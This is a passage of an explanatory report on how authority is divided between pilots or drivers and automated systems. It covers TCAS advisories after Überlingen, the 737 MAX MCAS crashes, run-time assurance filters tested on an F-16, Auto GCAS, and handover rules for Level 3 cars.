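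The Tupolev's descent was dangerous because TCAS units coordinate their advisories. If one aircraft receives "climb", the other will very probably receive "descend", so a crew that goes against its advisory is likely to move in the same direction, up or down, as the other aircraft. The controller could not take this into account because no equipment sent the advisories to his screen. He saw the Tupolev start to descend, considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus.

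The crew had reasons for trusting the controller. The Tupolev's operating manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, but it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions and TCAS as a help when contact with controllers was lost. None of the crew had practised with TCAS in a simulator, because their simulators lacked it. BFU thought they would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. It named the controller's late instruction and the crew's descent against the advisory as the immediate causes. It identified contradictory international and national rules for TCAS and the staffing at Zurich as underlying causes.

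#### The rule that an advisory comes first

Three months after the collision, BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) require pilots to follow an advisory whatever a controller had told them. ICAO changed its procedures in 2003. Pilots must now follow an advisory at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. A controller who learns of an advisory must stop directing that aircraft's flight path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

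The ranking makes sense given what each party can do in half a minute. TCAS reassesses the threat every second and gives both crews compatible advisories, while a controller works from a slower radar picture and speaks to one crew at a time. However, the rule has gaps. *AIRHILT* (2025), which presents a test system for detecting conflicts near airports, points out that TCAS is designed to withhold advisories at low altitude, so it cannot resolve a conflict on a runway.

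Under the rule, the machine's advisory takes precedence over the controller's instruction, but the captain keeps final authority, since a crew may still refuse an advisory that would fly them into a hillside. According to an FAA circular quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond to an advisory is effectively taking responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart.

### How often pilots follow advisories

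Pilots often depart from TCAS advisories, though estimates of the rate vary widely. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) cites a study of the Boston area in which only 13% of pilot responses were as prompt and strong as TCAS assumes. Some of the manoeuvres in the direction opposite to the advisory may have come from aircraft flying under visual flight rules.

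Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, studied 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, using a year of EUROCONTROL's radar data from core European airspace. They left one type of advisory out of the scoring because the radar data did not show its required vertical speed. They scored responses to the rest in two ways. The strict method checked whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed after eight seconds. The adjusted method gave credit for a change in the right direction, allowing for the reaction time and acceleration that TCAS assumes.

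| Measurement | Followed | Too weak or no response | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston area | 13% | 64% | 23% | – |
| Europe, strict method | 38% | 24% | 34% | 5% |
| Europe, adjusted method | 55% | 40% | 1% | 4% |

Most of the apparent disobedience in the strict European figures comes from the timing of the measurement. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS advises the pilot to level off. A pilot who responds exactly as the designers assume will still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute after eight seconds, and the strict method can count that as an opposite response. The 34% figure is nevertheless widely cited without this explanation. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, by the international federations of pilots (IFALPA) and controllers (IFATCA), cites it as an alarming trend.

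The adjusted figures are still concerning. Crews followed only about a third of "climb" and "descend" advisories, which require a bigger change than levelling off. Of the 38 crews in level flight when one of these advisories began, 24 made no measurable response. In close encounters, Michalski and Drozdowski found that aircraft whose crews followed a "descend" advisory passed an average of 407 feet above or below the other aircraft, compared with 60 feet for those that went the opposite way on the strict measure. These averages are based on only four and two cases, respectively.

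Radar data cannot show why a pilot did not comply. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* summarises a survey, conducted with the airline association IATA, of 3,800 pilots in 95 countries. They reported not following 15% of advisories, most often (in 45% of these cases) because they could see the other aircraft. This cannot explain all non-compliance, since the radar study also found poor compliance at high altitude, where closing speeds are higher and sightings less likely. Seeing the other aircraft can also falsely reassure pilots. The Tupolev's commander had seen the Boeing, but BFU concluded that darkness and a closing speed of over 700 knots made it impossible to avoid the collision by eye.

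The wording of an advisory can cause errors too. *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts* (Learmount) describes an A319 pilot who responded to "adjust vertical speed" by climbing much faster, when the advisory called for a slower climb. TCAS version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "level off".

#### Letting the autopilot comply

If pilots respond late or weakly, the autopilot could fly the manoeuvre. Airbus sells such a function, and the crew can switch to flying the advisory by hand at any time. According to Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, crews left the autopilot on in 91% of advisories in an analysis of more than 130,000 A350 and A380 flights. That rate alone does not show that the crews would have intervened if an advisory had been wrong.

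In a simulator study by Pritchett and Fleming (2013), *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, a controller directed airline pilots through busy traffic into Dallas-Fort Worth. The pilots complied fully with the collision-avoidance system's advisories in 68% of runs, but on average they were in compliance for 96.6% of an advisory's duration, so many of the lapses were brief. An automatic function raised the rate of full compliance but greatly reduced the share of time in compliance during "crossing climbs", in which the aircraft must climb through the other's altitude.

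*Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?* (Pritchett, 2014) reviews an earlier experiment in which pilots let the automation fly the manoeuvre in 83% of runs. They generally disconnected it when the advisory was confusing and the controller's instructions conflicted with it, as happened at Überlingen. If pilots switch the automation off in those cases, it helps least where the rule of precedence matters most. Pilots also had trouble afterwards remembering the autopilot modes and the controller's speed or altitude targets that had applied before the advisory.

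Training may help more when TCAS and a controller disagree. *Training pilots for collision avoidance within a realistic operating context* describes simulator sessions that deliberately gave pilots conflicting information from the two, and compliance in such conflicts rose.

### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

When pilots depart from the instructions of TCAS, the collision avoidance system, the instructions are usually right. But in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, pilots tried to counteract an automatic system that was acting on false data, and they lost control of the aircraft.

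The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At high angles of attack, they tend to lift the nose and reduce the force a pilot needs to pull back the control column. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to offset this. When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, with the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about ten seconds.

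Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report that a replacement angle-of-attack sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS used one sensor at a time and did not compare it with the other. The pilots could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches on the control wheel, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switches if the reading was still high. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed over to the first officer, whose shorter trim inputs did not make up for each new activation.

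On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped automatic nose-down trim. Boeing removed that protection for MCAS because a pilot would probably be pulling back in the conditions MCAS was designed for. Pilots could still shut off the electric trim with two cutout switches on the centre console. The crew of flight 610 did not use them, although the crew of the same aircraft's previous flight had done so and landed safely. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

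Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would quickly recognise unwanted trim and counter it. In September 2019, the NTSB reported that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, without reproducing the other effects of a failed sensor. The Lion Air crew also faced a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude at the same time. In its 2020 investigation, the US House transportation committee found that federal guidance was based on pilots responding within four seconds, but one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten. The Indonesian investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions were wrong, although they were consistent with industry guidelines.

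Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard. An angle-of-attack sensor had failed, and MCAS again pushed the nose down. This crew did use the cutout switches, as Boeing had advised after the first accident. But the engines were still at high thrust, and the aircraft was flying too fast for the pilots to turn the manual trim wheel. When electric trim came back on, MCAS activated again.

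Ethiopian investigators attributed the crash to MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS played a central role, but objected that the investigators had paid too little attention in their 2022 final report to the crew's performance, including how they managed their speed. Both judgements can be correct. When Boeing accepted a single sensor for MCAS, it counted on pilots being able to override the system. But the override worked only if the crew diagnosed the fault among several alarms and kept their speed low enough to turn the trim wheel by hand.

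Boeing's redesign compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree. MCAS can now activate only once for each high reading, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilot can counteract by pulling on the column.

### Should a pilot always be able to override?

The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations would make override a general requirement. Its *Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy* (2025) holds that pilots should have sole authority to choose the level of automation. They should be able to undo an automatic change immediately if it is wrong or safety requires it, and disengage a malfunctioning system completely. Taking control should not require "exceptional skill, alertness, or strength". The original MCAS failed this standard in nearly every respect. Airbus's hard limits also fall short of it, because a crew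 can override them only by switching off equipment that supplies the computers.

The European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* adds that a pilot with independent authority can resist commercial pressure from an airline. Neither association treats pilot authority as a reason to ignore the machine, and IFALPA and IFATCA urge crews to follow TCAS advisories promptly and correctly.

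One argument against a universal override is that some dangers develop faster than a person can understand them, which is why automatic ground-collision avoidance exists. Another is that an override lets a mistaken pilot defeat a correct system, as at Buffalo. By this reasoning, an override is worth having only if pilots prevent more harm by using it than they cause. That is hard to measure, because compliance studies count departures from advisories without establishing which were justified, and accident records leave out the flights that pilots saved. Aerospace America cites Pritchett as saying that technical malfunctions occur on roughly 20% of normal commercial flights and that pilots typically deal with them as routine work.

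Removing the override also raises the question of who is accountable for the result. The pilots' associations want whoever is accountable for a flight to have authority over it, so they would keep pilots in control. African Pilot (2026) describes this principle as central to their joint position on artificial intelligence. The alternative is to hold the manufacturer accountable for any task that the pilot cannot perform. The FAA framework partly does this by making the designer responsible for a system that is safe given how pilots can be expected to behave. But the captain remains legally responsible for the flight, even when a task is fully automated.

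Pritchett would design pilots and automation to depend on each other, rather than choose between an independent machine and a human supervisor. People are poor at watching for rare failures, she argues, and most automation cannot recognise its own limits and call for help, so a supervisor must notice the problem, understand it and intervene in time. In her design, the automation would announce what it is doing and why, and request help as it nears its limits. It would also explain its plans in advance, as one pilot might tell another that they will slow down if they meet turbulence. The machine could handle routine radio calls and system checks, leaving pilots to do more of the flying.

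Pritchett calls the pilot and the automation a team, a word the FAA advises against. The disagreement is largely about wording, since the FAA also wants designers to give pilots the information and controls they need in unforeseen conditions. A harder problem for Pritchett's proposal is that the automation must detect its own errors before it can report them. On the 737 MAX, comparing the two sensors would have exposed the fault. On the Lufthansa A321, the two faulty sensors gave matching readings, so the computers would have wrongly reported that the aircraft was about to stall.

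## Systems that take control to prevent a crash

A pilot who has lost consciousness can neither override a machine nor answer its request for help. For emergencies like this, engineers build systems that leave the pilot in charge until a crash is close and then take over. The general method is run-time assurance, in which a trusted monitor corrects or replaces the commands of a pilot or controller before the vehicle crosses a safety limit. It works as a repeating cycle:

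1. A pilot, or software that nobody has proved safe, proposes a command.
2. The monitor uses a model of the vehicle to predict where the command would lead.
3. If the predicted path stays within the limits, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If it does not, a trusted backup replaces or adjusts the command.

Engineers then have to verify only the monitor and the backup, which can be much simpler than the main controller. This matters most for controllers that use neural networks. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) note in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* that formal proofs about such networks still cover only small problems and short time spans. A designer who cannot prove that a network will always behave safely can still limit what its commands do to the vehicle. ASTM International's standard F3269 covers the use of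 this method for complex aircraft functions.

### Switching and filtering

The oldest well-known version is the Simplex architecture, which *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) traces to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues. A high-performance controller runs the vehicle until the monitor detects a threat to safety, then a simpler, verified controller takes over completely. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same arrangement for vehicles that use large AI models.

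Because the backup has full control after a switch, engineers can test its behaviour in advance. But the switch discards the pilot's command entirely, even if a small change would have been enough. A filter changes the command only as far as safety requires. If a pilot near a minimum altitude commands a descent of 3,000 feet per minute, a filter might allow 1,000. The pilot keeps flying, but the aircraft no longer does exactly what the pilot commands, much as with envelope protection on an Airbus.

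### Control barrier functions

Many filters use a control barrier function. Engineers choose a function h of the vehicle's state x, meaning its position, speed and so on. The function is positive inside the limits, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it, so the safe set consists of all states where h(x) ≥ 0. The filter allows only commands that satisfy:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the safety margin h changes, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin can shrink no faster than α times its current value. At the boundary h is zero, so the margin cannot shrink and the vehicle cannot cross. A vehicle that starts with a positive margin h₀ and always obeys the condition still has a margin of at least h₀e^(−αt) after t seconds, which never reaches zero.

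In an invented example, an aircraft must stay above 1,000 feet, so h is its height in feet above that floor and dh/dt is its vertical speed. If α is 0.1 per second, the aircraft may descend at no more than 0.1h feet per second.

| Altitude (feet) | Height above floor, h (feet) | Fastest descent allowed (feet per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| 1,500 | 500 | 3,000 |
| 1,200 | 200 | 1,200 |
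| 1,050 | 50 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

If the pilot holds a descent of 3,000 feet per minute, the filter does nothing until the aircraft reaches 1,500 feet, then slows the descent continuously. After 10 seconds the aircraft is 184 feet above the floor and descending at about 1,100 feet per minute, and after 30 seconds it is 25 feet above the floor and almost level. The pilot can climb away at any time, because the condition restricts only movement towards the floor.

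α determines how early and how strongly the filter acts. If α were 0.5, the filter would not act until the aircraft was 100 feet above the floor, but it would then need an upward acceleration of about 0.8 g, compared with 0.16 g for the earlier value of α.

This example assumes that the aircraft can follow each new limit on its descent exactly. A real aircraft needs time and height to level off. If it is 100 feet above the floor and descending at 100 feet per second, a 2 g pull-up will take about 155 feet to stop the descent. The aircraft is still inside its limits, but it will cross the floor whatever the filter does. Designers therefore need a smaller safe set that contains only the states from which the vehicle can still recover.

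One way to find that set is to simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state and record the smallest margin. If that margin is zero or more and the manoeuvre ends in a condition the vehicle can safely maintain, recovery is still possible. The computer can repeat this calculation during flight, so engineers do not have to map every safe state in advance.

### Flight tests on an F-16

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe what they believe to be the first use of a control-barrier method on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. Their filter, Guardrails, simulates a backup manoeuvre in this way and then blends two commands:

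command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The weight λ equals e^(−βh), where h is the smallest margin in the simulated recovery and β is a setting. When the margin is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has almost full control, but as the margin shrinks to zero, λ rises to 1 and the backup takes over completely. This blend replaces the test on dh/dt, which would require heavy computation for a realistic aircraft model. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn away from forbidden airspace.

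The team flew Guardrails in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, with the test pilot school at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The five flights covered 14 test points, and the pilots tried to break the limits.

| Limit | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Load between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard for much more than 4 g | The load exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g |
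| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Pushed towards the ceiling, then the floor | The aircraft stayed inside but bobbed up and down near the limits |
| A boundary around forbidden airspace (a geofence) | Flew straight at it, then kept trying to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned parallel to the boundary and stayed outside |
| Geofence and altitude floor | Flew at the geofence with the nose about five degrees down | Guardrails banked to about 60 degrees and commanded 1 to 3 g |
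| Geofence, floor and load | Attacked the limits repeatedly, once over ten minutes | The aircraft respected the geofence and floor, with slight excess loads |

The size of the correction varied widely. In the altitude test, λ stayed below 1 throughout, so the pilot always had some control. Beside the geofence, λ was close to 1, and the pilot's aggressive roll commands had little effect. The pilot regained control within seconds of turning away from a limit.

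The excess loads occurred because Guardrails enforced the load limit only by capping the command, and its model made the aircraft's response look smoother than it was. Guardrails also started intervening further from the altitude floor than necessary. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and the filter could not prevent this because its model did not include changes in airspeed. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

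All 14 tests succeeded by the team's criteria, but a system that failed one such test in ten would still pass all 14 about 23% of the time. The altitude floor was an imaginary surface thousands of feet up, and no other aircraft served as an obstacle. A human flew every test, but Singletary and colleagues also intend Guardrails to supervise AI controllers, which might probe the limits in ways that a test pilot would not. In *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*, D'Urso (2026) reported in July that the US military was already flight-testing AI-capable F-16s under human supervision.

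### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used a switching system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on its F-16s since 2014. It guards against controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often while disoriented, distracted or unconscious from high g-forces. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). Engineers had earlier tried six manual warning systems on the F-16, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports, but an unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning.

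The monitor predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of terrain heights. If a collision is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, as described in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The pilot does not have to act but can override the manoeuvre. A pilot who recognises that they are disoriented can also start a recovery themselves, according to the F-16 pilot Lemoine. Military & Aerospace Electronics describes a version that prompts the pilot first, takes over if there is no response, and returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path.

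#### Why avoiding the ground comes last

The designers gave the system three priorities, which FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to building open-source versions, lists in order:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere with normal flying.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

Preventing collisions is the system's only purpose, but it ranks last among the design priorities because a pull-up based on a false reading of which way is up could fly a working aircraft into the ground. The system therefore switches itself off if it cannot verify the aircraft's attitude.

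The second priority matters because pilots turn off a system that keeps taking control needlessly during ordinary flying, after which it can't prevent a crash. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* also ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a report for the FAA, defines a nuisance activation as one that is unnecessary but does not require the pilot to act quickly to stay safe. If an activation would lead to danger unless the pilot stepped in, the report treats it as an unsafe condition, which breaches the first priority.

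#### How acting late preserves discretion

Fighter pilots often fly towards the ground on purpose. Several seconds before impact, a dive is still unlikely to end in a crash, because nearly all pilots will pull up. A pilot who meant to recover would normally have started before the point where only an immediate, hard pull can save the aircraft. A pilot who hasn't started by then very likely needs help. If the system waits until that point to take control, it leaves the pilot completely free to fly as they judge best until then.

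The harder the system can pull up, the longer it can wait before taking control. A jet diving at 30 degrees and 450 knots loses about 600 feet in a 5 g pull-up, so the pull-up can begin about 1.6 seconds before impact. A 2 g pull-up loses about 2,300 feet and has to begin about six seconds before impact. These figures leave out the time needed to roll level and build up to the full g-load. A system limited to 2 g would have to take over from many pilots who still had several seconds to recover by themselves.

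It makes sense for an automated system to wait for a human only while the system can still prevent the crash itself. Uber's car in Tempe delayed braking for one second, and by then it could no longer avoid the crash. Auto GCAS calculates the last moment at which its own recovery would still work and uses that as its deadline.

Letting the pilot override the system suits its main purpose, because an unconscious pilot cannot misuse the override and an alert one can cancel a false pull-up. The system protects a disoriented pilot less well, because that pilot may resist a correct recovery, as the captain resisted the stick pusher near Buffalo.

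#### The record of saves

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s in 12 incidents since late 2014. One of the pilots was a student who blacked out during a high-speed manoeuvre and woke as the aircraft was recovering. In another case, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the system recovered the aircraft just over 500 feet above the ground. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved. AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from ground collisions.

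These are counts of crashes that did not happen, so each one depends on a judgement about what the pilot would otherwise have done. There is little doubt when the pilot was unconscious. FAA VAIL Project adds that the F-16 had no accidents of this type in the first eight years after the system was installed. The totals do not show how often Auto GCAS took control needlessly, which is the evidence needed to judge how well it meets its second priority.

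More air forces are adopting the ground collision avoidance system. Lockheed Martin's head in Israel repeated the figure of at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft saved when announcing a sale for Israel's F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will also begin fitting the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

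#### A version for light aircraft

Light aircraft cannot use the fighter's recovery because they climb less well and certified autopilots generally command less than 2 g. A single straight pull-up would have to start early and would often interfere with the pilot's flying. But light aircraft also fly more slowly and can turn tightly, so FAA VAIL Project describes a controller with at least three escape routes: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. If a ridge blocks one route, the system can wait to take control as long as another remains open.

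LeClair and colleagues tested this kind of system on 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours, using NASA software designed with F3269 in mind. The software interfered little with normal flying and avoided the terrain in re-creations of past accidents. The tests also exposed critical deficiencies in the software.

LeClair and colleagues propose sending the system's commands through an existing certified autopilot and keeping the autopilot's own limits in force. A faulty command could then cause a manoeuvre only at normal rates, and could not drive the controls to their extremes. Even a normal manoeuvre can be dangerous near the ground, so the pilot must be able to disconnect the system immediately. LeClair and colleagues accept that any such system will have some chance of causing a crash, and think regulators should weigh that chance against the crashes it prevents, as they do for TCAS.

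### When the monitor or the backup is wrong

A monitor offers little protection if it fails together with the system it checks. In May 2023, a US Air Force F-16 partially lost electrical power 11 seconds after taking off in South Korea. In less than 30 seconds, essential systems began to fail, including Auto GCAS and the navigation system that shows the pilot the horizon, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The aircraft was in thick cloud, and with unreliable flight data the pilot lost control and ejected safely, according to Air Force Times (2024). The same fault affected both the pilot's ability to stay oriented and Auto GCAS, which is meant to help disoriented pilots.

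A monitor with perfect sensors can also make errors if its model of the aircraft is wrong. Guardrails models the F-16 as a single point with no angle of attack, flying through still air. The mathematical guarantee applies to that simplified aircraft and holds for the real one only as far as the two behave alike. Singletary and colleagues point to robots that have worked well with filters based on even simpler models, but the excess loads show that small differences between model and aircraft matter close to a limit.

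A further difficulty for cars is that their monitors depend on software to identify what is on the road. Zheng and colleagues warn that sensor noise and uncertainty carry over into the description of the scene that a monitor checks. Even a monitor that calculated braking distances perfectly might not have saved the woman in Tempe if it had relied on the same predictions of her path. Zheng and colleagues propose that the perception software report when its output is uncertain, so that the monitor can allow for it.

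A backup that is safe in most situations may be dangerous in others. At 300 knots and 60 degrees of bank, a level turn like the one in Guardrails is about 2.8 kilometres across, so another aircraft or a second geofence on the side it turns towards could make it unsafe. The manoeuvre also depends on the aircraft starting upright. LeClair and colleagues would not require their system to recover an aircraft that is already out of control. Engineers therefore must work out which states each backup can handle, and the monitor must act before the vehicle leaves those states.

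Control can also pass back and forth rapidly at a limit. The backup moves the vehicle to safety, the monitor returns control, and the pilot pushes towards the limit again. A switching system can reduce this by requiring a larger margin to return control than to take it. Blending avoids abrupt switches, but the VISTA still bobbed up and down when its pilot pushed against the floor, because λ rose and fell as the margin changed. Singletary and colleagues could have damped the motion by giving the backup more weight near the limit, but they wanted the pilot to keep adequate control there.

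### Safe commands that ruin a journey

A monitor that checks only for crashes may approve a series of safe commands that leave a vehicle unable to finish its trip. Tsai and Hariri studied this in a driving simulator by inserting faults into the high-level commands. These faults caused a car to skip required checkpoints, enter restricted areas or use up its fuel budget. They ran each method 108 times.

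The car completed 44% of its trips with no run-time assurance. It completed the same share with a Simplex system that monitored only driving safety and detected none of the planted faults. Tsai and Hariri's monitor, which predicted each command's effect on safety and the rest of the trip, raised completion to 73%. The comparison gave their monitor an advantage, since it was the only one that both used the trip's requirements and predicted the effects of commands. The simulations also covered only three checkpoint layouts.

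A monitor that checked the trip's requirements without looking ahead detected a problem in 41% of runs, but completion stayed at 44% because it usually intervened too late. Completion rose to 52% when the monitor looked one step ahead and to 72% at four steps, with almost no gain beyond that. However, at four steps the monitor rejected about 8% of commands that were fine, compared with 1% at one step.

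The improved system still failed 30 times, each time even though the fallback had activated. The fallback kept the car in its lane and slowed it down, which could not undo a missed turn or clear a way through dense traffic. The system in an F-16 can wait until the last second to take control because a 5 g pull-up returns the aircraft to open sky. If a car turns onto a low road during a storm and water then covers both ends, braking will keep it out of the water but leave it trapped. The system should reject the command to take that road, or ask a person about it, before the car turns.

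## Handing control back to a driver or pilot

When automation reaches a limit it cannot deal with alone, it often hands the controls to a person, and the vehicle keeps moving while the handover takes place. Six things have to happen:

1. The system detects that it needs a person.
2. It alerts that person.
3. The person turns their attention to the vehicle.
4. They work out what is happening.
5. They choose a response and act.
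6. They bring the vehicle under steady control.

Suppose a car driving itself towards roadworks at 100 km/h alerts the driver, who grips the wheel after three seconds but needs another seven to see that the lane ahead is closed and that a lorry is alongside. The car travels about 80 metres before the driver is holding the wheel, and about 280 metres before the driver can safely choose a lane. An experiment that timed only how long the driver took to grip the wheel would record a takeover time of three seconds.

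People can also act before they understand the situation, and may make it worse. How quickly they touch the controls is therefore a poor guide to whether a handover was safe.

### What the UN rules require

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out how a Level 3 car must hand over control. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The original rules took effect in January 2021 and applied only up to 60 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. Amendments that took effect on 4 January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for automatic lane changes.

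The regulation separates planned events, such as reaching a motorway exit, from unplanned ones, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry. Before a planned event, the car must issue its transition demand early enough to stop in time if the driver does not respond. For an unplanned event, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem.

| Time since the demand began | What happens |
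|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The system keeps driving, and the car's screens stop showing anything unrelated to driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | The demand becomes more insistent |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver has not taken over, the car begins to bring itself to a stop |

The car should normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared during that stop. At 130 km/h, it travels about 360 metres in the first ten seconds and another 160 metres while braking, so unless it slows down sooner, it must issue the demand at least 520 metres before a planned event.

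The ten seconds are a minimum wait before the car starts to stop, but a hazard may leave less time than that. A car travelling at 130 km/h that detects a fallen load 100 metres ahead will reach it in under three seconds. The regulation makes the system responsible for handling that emergency. If braking at less than 5 metres per second squared could not prevent a collision, the system must brake harder, up to the car's full braking capacity, or swerve where appropriate. If the system works and detects the hazard, a driver who is slow to take over should cause an awkward stop rather than a crash.

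A severe failure weakens this protection. The car may then begin to stop immediately, and the regulation allows for the possibility that the system may no longer meet its other requirements.

The car must also check that someone is available to take over. It issues a transition demand if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it warns the driver, then issues a transition demand if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds. If a driver fell asleep just after passing these checks, the car could therefore have to drive safely for at least 55 seconds with nobody ready to help: 30 before the warning, 15 more before the transition demand and at least another ten before it began to stop.

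### How long drivers take

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a motorway simulator to resume control when they felt ready, without time pressure. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and generally took longer if they had been reading. The slowest drivers matter most when choosing how long the car should wait, and an average would hide them. Some participants would still have been preparing to drive if the car had waited only the UN minimum before beginning to stop.

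In a meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a device, and when the car combined a visual alert with sound or vibration. Age had no consistent effect. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues summarise these findings in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*

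Drivers given less time to take over do so sooner but less effectively, according to a research review, *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025). In one of the reviewed studies, drivers took an average of about 5.6 seconds to take over in non-urgent situations. In a 2014 simulator study by Merat and colleagues, drivers typically resumed control 10 to 15 seconds after the automation disengaged, and needed up to 40 seconds to drive stably. The delays were long partly because the automation disengaged at unpredictable times.

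Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which drivers took at least 15 seconds to return to watching the road as much as they would in normal driving. A driver could therefore take control well within ten seconds and still be poorly aware of the traffic.

Hua and colleagues conclude that no single takeover time is safe in all conditions. In one study they cite, ten seconds was enough for drivers to deal with a simple road blockage, but another found that ten seconds might be too short for people who had been reading or using a tablet. These results make it hard to justify relying on the driver to take over by a fixed deadline, but they are compatible with a rule that the car must keep protecting itself after the deadline passes.

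#### When the driver's input does not count

A driver can respond quickly and still fail to take over. In *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025) tested a BMW 740d on roads around Düsseldorf for the Dutch research organisation TNO. The car's Level 3 system, Personal Pilot, drives in motorway queues at up to 60 km/h.

In one test, the traffic ahead sped up a few seconds after a driver had switched the system on. The car signalled the driver to take over without the advance warning that its manual describes for some situations. The driver pressed the accelerator to the floor, but because their hands were only resting lightly on the wheel, the car did not respond until they gripped it firmly.

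The car was following the UN regulation, under which pressing a pedal ends automated driving only if the driver is also holding the wheel. The rule prevents an accidental press from disengaging the system, but here the driver had reacted sensibly and did not know why nothing happened. Van der Ploeg and colleagues suggest that when the driver presses the pedal, the car could give a spoken or other audible prompt to grip the wheel.

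On another drive, the BMW detected roadworks and displayed a message that Personal Pilot was "ending soon", without a countdown. The driver took it as an early reminder. When an alarm and flashing lights followed, the driver was already watching the road and took over promptly. Someone absorbed in a phone might have missed the first message and only started paying attention to the road when the alarm sounded. These two episodes cannot show how often such confusion occurs, but they reveal problems that would not be visible in an average reaction time.

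#### What simulators cannot show

Most takeover research uses simulators, which let researchers repeat a dangerous situation exactly without risking a crash. But simulators reproduce the variety of real roads and traffic poorly. Participants also know they cannot be hurt, and usually expect something to happen before the session ends. An hour-long laboratory session therefore provides little evidence of how a commuter would respond after using the system for a year without trouble.

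These flaws can bias the results in either direction. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a road study in which drivers responded faster than in simulators, and others in which responses became faster over repeated rides. But people who expect a takeover request may respond faster than they would after months without one.

Bazilinskyy and colleagues studied eight professional driving assessors in real traffic jams in the Netherlands. Each assessor sat in the back of a car at a dummy steering wheel, watching a live view of the road on a screen, while a hidden professional drove. The assessors could take their eyes off the road when the "automation" was on, but they generally kept monitoring traffic and anticipating problems.

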